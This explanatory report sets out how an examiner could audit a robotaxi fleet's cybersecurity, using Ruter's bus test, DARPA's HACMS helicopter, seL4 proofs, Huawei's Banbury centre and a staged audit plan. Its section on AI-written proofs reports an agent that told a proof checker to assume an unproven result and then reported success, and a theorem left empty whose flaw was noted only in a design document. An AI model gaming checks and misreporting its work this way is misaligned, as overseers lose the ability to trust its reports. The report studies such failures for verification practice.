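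Yutong disputes the implication, saying that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not the control of the vehicle, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Both accounts could be true, because Ruter described what the connection makes possible and Yutong described how it uses the connection. To settle the matter, an examiner could ask Yutong to sign a harmless update for the power system, send it without the operator's approval, and see whether the bus installs it. Ruter's account does not describe such an attempt or report that anyone stopped the bus, so it does not demonstrate outside control.

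The test was still useful, because Ruter learned how to protect itself. The bus had only one route from the outside world to its critical functions, so Ruter could easily cut that route off. Ruter is also adding a delay to incoming signals so it can inspect an update before the bus receives it. A robotaxi operator could delay updates in the same way, but not advice, which is useless after a few seconds. Ruter expects buses to become harder to secure as their systems become more integrated, and it compares the functions of its present buses to those of a car from 2016. A robotaxi is far more integrated than those buses, so tracing its connections would take longer and the examiner would need its maker's help.

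### Changing one message at a time

An examiner can test the formula for no influence almost directly on a test bench. The vehicle's computers receive the same recorded sensor data in every run, so s stays fixed, and the examiner changes only the messages. Complicated computers rarely produce identical results twice, so the examiner should first repeat runs with identical inputs to measure the normal variation. If the steering command varies by 0.1 degrees between identical runs, a difference of 0.1 degrees after a change to the music stream is not evidence of influence, but a difference of 2 degrees shows that the music system can affect the steering.

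Once a message has made the vehicle choose a different path, the recorded camera images no longer show what the vehicle would see. From that point the test needs a simulator, and the result also depends on how realistic the simulator is.

The gateway is easier to test, though not exhaustively. A standard message on the CAN bus has one of 2,048 labels and up to eight bytes of content. An examiner can send all 2,048 labels from the connected side within seconds and record which ones reach the driving side. But eight bytes can take about 18 billion billion values, and trying them all for one label would take about 585,000 years at a million a second. A bench test can therefore check the gateway's list of permitted labels, but to know how the vehicle treats every permitted message, an examiner has to read the code or prove properties of it.

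### Three hundred false messages

The onboard check needs a real vehicle on a closed track. The examiner might suggest a path through a dummy pedestrian, approve a manoeuvre with an expired message, or cut the link while the car is creeping forward under remote control. Before each trial, the examiner writes down which commands S(s) allows, so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the car's response.

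If the examiner draws 300 dangerous messages at random from a large collection and the vehicle refuses them all, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that it would wrongly accept less than about 1% of such messages. A vehicle that accepts a share p of them would refuse 300 in a row with probability (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% when p is 1% and lower when p is larger. In general, the upper limit at 95% confidence after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the company then repairs the fault, the examiner has to draw new messages, because the repaired vehicle will certainly refuse the message that exposed the fault.

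A 1% limit on the failure rate is not reassuring, because an intruder who used an agent's stolen account to answer 120 requests an hour could get about one dangerous message accepted every hour. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the examiner would need 3 million trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, 300 track trials take 50 hours, but 3 million would take 57 years of continuous testing, so nearly all of them would have to be simulations.

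The bigger problem is that an attacker chooses which messages to send instead of drawing them at random. For example, an onboard check might count the points in a suggested path with a counter that returns to zero at 256. It would then check none of the points in a path of exactly 256 and accept the path wherever it leads. If the test paths have between 2 and 1,000 points, about one in 1,000 has 256, and 300 random trials have a 74% chance of missing the fault. An attacker who has read the code sends 256 points and succeeds every time. Random trials, however many, measure only the 0.1% failure rate on random paths, not the attacker's success rate.

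Examiners therefore have to choose messages as an attacker would, while consulting the source code. They can also use fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of odd inputs and looks for those that cause problems. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes finding real faults this way in industrial software with millions of lines of code. He adds that the number of faults found depends as much on how reliable the software already was as on how clever the search is, and that finding no faults does not guarantee that there are none.

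### The helicopter and its camera

The most demanding public test of this kind involved Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. It was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that tried to protect existing vehicles with software backed by mathematical proofs. In 2013 a team of professional attackers hired by DARPA got into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by the researchers who supplied the core software. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could do this, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

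The helicopter's computers are divided much like a robotaxi's. A mission computer communicates with the ground and runs the cameras, and a separate flight computer does the flying. The HACMS team split the mission computer's software into compartments. They put the camera software, which they assumed an attacker would control, in one compartment. Only a small trusted component in another compartment could pass commands to the flight computer, and it passed only those from the genuine ground station.

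The attackers then had six weeks with the modified helicopter and failed to get in. DARPA next gave them full administrator rights inside the camera compartment. They also had all the code and documentation, but they could not get out of the compartment. They failed again in a later test during flight, with two test pilots on board.

This is much stronger evidence than most penetration tests provide. Attackers had broken into the earlier version, so their later failure cannot be explained by a weak team or a helicopter that was never vulnerable. They also started inside the camera compartment, so the test did not depend on finding a first way in, which is partly luck. A robotaxi examiner could do both, first having the team attack an older release with known flaws, then starting them in the entertainment unit, at an agent's desk and on a company server.

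Few robotaxi companies have a suitable older version. The company could instead hide ten known flaws in a test build. If the team finds nine, it would probably also have found a real flaw of a similar kind. If it finds only two, finding no real flaws is weak evidence that there are none.

The HACMS results have limits that matter for a robotaxi. The researchers assumed that the cryptography was sound, and they excluded radio jamming and attacks that flood the link with traffic. Jamming is a much bigger concern for a fleet that may stop in the road when it loses contact. The trusted component also accepted whatever the genuine ground station sent, so it would not stop harmful commands from a dishonest remote agent. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) criticizes the approach on this point, because it stops malformed or unauthenticated commands but not harmful ones in the proper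 form.

DARPA also claims more than its researchers do when it says that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment. The researchers had proved theorems about the core software and its configuration, but they acknowledge that the step from those theorems to the security of the whole system was still informal.

### What a proof covers

The core software was seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Its developers wrote a specification of how seL4 should behave and a computer-checkable proof that the code does only what the specification allows. The proof covers all inputs, not only those that someone has tested.

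Further proofs show that a program running on the kernel cannot change another program's data, or learn anything about another program, without permission. Applied to a robotaxi, the property that programs cannot learn about one another is the narrow form of the no-influence claim. If the driving software cannot learn anything about the passengers' music, its commands cannot depend on the music, and A(s, a, m) = A(s, a, m′).

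The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists parts of the kernel that people have reviewed by hand rather than proved correct, including the start-up code and the handwritten machine instructions. The proof also does not cover timing, so one program may still learn something from how long another takes. The seL4 Foundation also lists assumptions about the hardware and direct memory access, which lets a device such as a radio chip write to memory without going through the processor. An examiner would have to check separately that the vehicle's modem cannot write to the driving software's memory this way. On some processors the proof extends to the finished machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. A driving computer would probably need a version that runs on several processor cores at once, and Trustworthy Systems' *The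 seL4 verification project* lists the proof for such a version as still under way.

A proved kernel also does not protect against false advice that arrives through the permitted channel. That requires a proof of bounded influence, which nobody can give directly for a driving system built on large neural networks. But bounded influence can be proved if a small program F sits between the whole driving system, P, and the actuators. F passes on a command from P if it lies in S(s), and otherwise substitutes a fallback, such as a controlled stop, that also lies in S(s). The vehicle's behaviour is then A(s, e) = F(s, P(s, e)). Since F's output always lies in S(s), bounded influence holds for every message, even if an intruder has taken over P.

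The argument depends on a kernel that isolates P from F, an update system that prevents anyone from replacing F without approval, and F having enough information about s to determine which commands are safe. How much information F needs varies a great deal between rules.

| Rule in S(s) | What F has to know | What a proof would settle |
|---|---|---|
| No remote driving above 10 mph | Wheel speed, and whether a person is driving | Nearly everything, if the wheel sensors work |
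| No turn too sharp for the speed | Wheel speed and steering angle | Nearly everything, on the same condition |
| No path through an object | A list of nearby objects from the perception software | That F obeys the list, but not that the list is complete |
| No passing a school bus that is loading | That the vehicle ahead is a school bus and its signals are on | Very little |

The first two rules need only a few lines of code and would stop the most violent things an intruder could do. The last rule depends on how well the vehicle interprets the scene.

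### Have AI-written proofs made this affordable?

The work involved used to be a good reason not to ask for proofs. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Donaldson notes that redoing the proof after a single later addition to the kernel took about another person-year. No robotaxi company would accept a delay like that for each update.

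AI has changed this in the past year. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how AI agents proved the correctness of xv6, a small operating-system kernel that universities use for teaching. It has 6,657 lines, which makes it similar in size to seL4. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers. The agents wrote about 1.3 million lines of proof, which a conventional program called Rocq then checked, so nobody has to trust the AI. The researchers also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

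The time needed to update the proof after later changes matters more for a fleet. The researchers updated the proof 26 times to match a new version of xv6. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took the agents 35 minutes, and the slowest took about 12 hours. If updates were as fast for a component such as F, a company could update the proof for each release before sending it out.

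The comparison with seL4 makes the AI look somewhat better than it should. Two MIT researchers who specialise in this field designed the overall approach and typed about 6,000 instructions to the agents. Their theorem also doesn't yet cover whether one program can learn about another, which is the property a robotaxi examiner would most want proved. Still, two people working for 102 days, weekends included, put in little more than half a person-year. Differences in scope are unlikely to explain the whole gap between that and the 20 person-years for seL4.

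Work on other software supports this. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to write and verify security software, including the kinds of protocol that protect a vehicle's link to its servers, and estimates that supervising them took 20 to 40 times less human effort than verifying the software by hand. The estimate comes from one comparison between about six hours of supervision and six weeks of a junior developer's work, and for most of the software the proofs rule out only crashes and similar errors. Companies that don't want to send their code to an AI provider can use a smaller model that runs locally, though this option is weaker. One that Zhang and colleagues trained proved about 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project.

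When proofs are easy to produce, the weak point is the statement being proved. In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two fields when calculating an encryption key. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the mistake was discovered only when the software tried to communicate with an independent program. On another occasion, an agent that could not complete a proof told the checker to assume the result, then reported success. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that one of their theorems, about recovery after a power failure, was empty because it assumed a fresh disk at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

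An examiner should therefore read the theorem and its assumptions and let the computer check the proof. For the main xv6 result, this means reading about 4,600 lines of definitions and an existing 21,000-line model of the processor instead of 1.6 million lines of proof. According to a panel description in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), certification schemes still resist requiring formal verification in any meaningful way.

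### Is the reviewed software the software in the car?

A review or proof of software applies only to vehicles that run that software. In its long effort to examine equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, the British government learned how hard it is to check which software a machine runs. In November 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security specialists could study its source code on behalf of the government and the phone networks. The specialists also wanted to show that the equipment in British networks ran this code.

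The obvious check is to rebuild the software from the reviewed source code and compare the result with the file that the company ships. Reviewers of Huawei's software could not do this for years because Huawei's build process made it nearly impossible, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The computers that built the software still held leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools gave different results each time. Components with the same version number had significantly different contents. The centre managed a repeatable build of one product, but no British network could use that version.

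In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied eight product builds that met the requirement and committed to doing the same for all the network products it sold in Britain, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which supervised the work, did not think the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. But a build process that nobody can reproduce would hide a deliberately inserted flaw as easily as a careless one.

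A robotaxi company with modern tools should find matching much easier, and the Oversight Board regards it as a normal by-product of good engineering. If a company could not do it, that would itself be a serious finding. The Board also warned that a match is not evidence of quality or security. In 2018 the centre reported to the networks several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in Huawei's products.

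Matching covers only the file that the company ships, so the examiner must also confirm that every car runs it. If 40 cars in a fleet of 4,000 ran something else, an examiner who inspected 100 cars at random would have a 36% chance of missing all of them. Remote attestation can check every car. As a car starts, a protected chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs. The examiner sends the car a random number, and the chip returns the fingerprints and that number, signed with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the car from replaying an old answer.

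Attestation has to cover all the computers that matter for control of the car, including the gateway and the brake controller. The examiner must also visit a sample of cars to confirm that each key belongs to the car it claims to come from. Otherwise, a car with altered software could forward the examiner's request to an unaltered car and return that car's answer. Like secure start-up, attestation does not detect an intruder who gets in through a bug after the car has started.

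The examiner can use signing records to help check the claim about approvals. If the device that holds the signing key counts its signatures, and the count has risen by 14 since the last visit while the company lists 13 releases, somebody has signed something that is not on the list. To check remote sessions, the examiner can compare the company's logs with those stored in the vehicles and with the mobile network's records of when each vehicle exchanged data.

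### An audit plan

The Huawei centre belonged to Huawei, so the Oversight Board had an accounting firm check every year that the company was not interfering. The Board insisted that only the government should choose which products to examine, and complained in 2021 that a contractual matter had limited that choice in practice. In 2020, Huawei was also late in meeting six of nine hardware requests. For a robotaxi audit, a regulator should therefore choose the examiner, the company should pay through the regulator, and the examiner should pick the test cars from those in service. The contract should set delivery dates, and the examiner should publicly report any delay.

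The steps below are ordered so that the cheap ones come first and the results of each can guide the next. The durations are rough estimates for one vehicle model and total about five months.

| Step | Access the examiner needs | What the examiner publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claims: S(s), the fleet limit, the approvals, the assumed attackers (2 weeks) | Engineers and lawyers who can commit the company | All of it, before any test |
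| 2. Review the design and trace every radio and port to the actuators (4 weeks) | Drawings, source code on company premises, one car to take apart | The number of routes in, and which outside companies can use them |
| 3. Match the software and collect attestation reports (2 weeks) | Build tools, signed releases, every car's report | Version fingerprints and the share of cars that match |
| 4. Bench tests and simulated false messages (3 weeks) | A set of the car's computers, recorded sensor data | Numbers of trials and failures for each type of message |
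| 5. Track tests with 300 random messages and others chosen from the code (2 weeks) | Three cars from service, an agent's console | The same, with speeds and the limits tested |
| 6. Attack team, starting outside and then inside (6 weeks) | A copy of the servers, an agent's login, administrator rights on the entertainment unit | Starting points, hours spent, number and severity of findings |
| 7. Logs and signing records (1 week) | Logs from vehicles, servers and signing devices | Whether the records agree |

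Software matching comes before the tests because otherwise the examiner might test software that the fleet does not run. The log check comes last so that the examiner can compare the company's logs with the attack team's diary and see how much of a known intrusion the logs recorded. The examiner should withhold the details of a flaw until the company has repaired it or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first, but publish the number of open flaws immediately.

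The results apply only to the versions tested, so the plan also needs rules for updates. The company should ship F, the gateway software and the remote-control functions as separate files, each with its own published fingerprint. The examiner can then see which parts an update changed without relying on the company's description.

| What has changed | What the examiner repeats |
|---|---|
| Maps and service areas | Nothing, as long as F still enforces its limits whatever the map contains |
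| Driving software, including neural networks | Software matching, bench tests and simulated messages, before the whole fleet gets the release |
| F, the gateway, logins or the handling of keys | The same, plus track tests, any proofs, and two weeks of attacks on the changed part |
| New powers for remote staff, a new vehicle model, or another company with the right to send updates | The whole audit |

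Even without such a change, the whole audit should take place every two years, the interval Britain set for examining each relevant Huawei product. The company should be free to send out urgent safety repairs at once, but the public record should list the new version as unexamined until the examiner has repeated the tests. Anyone reading the record could then see if a company used this exception too often and was running its fleet on software that nobody outside had checked.
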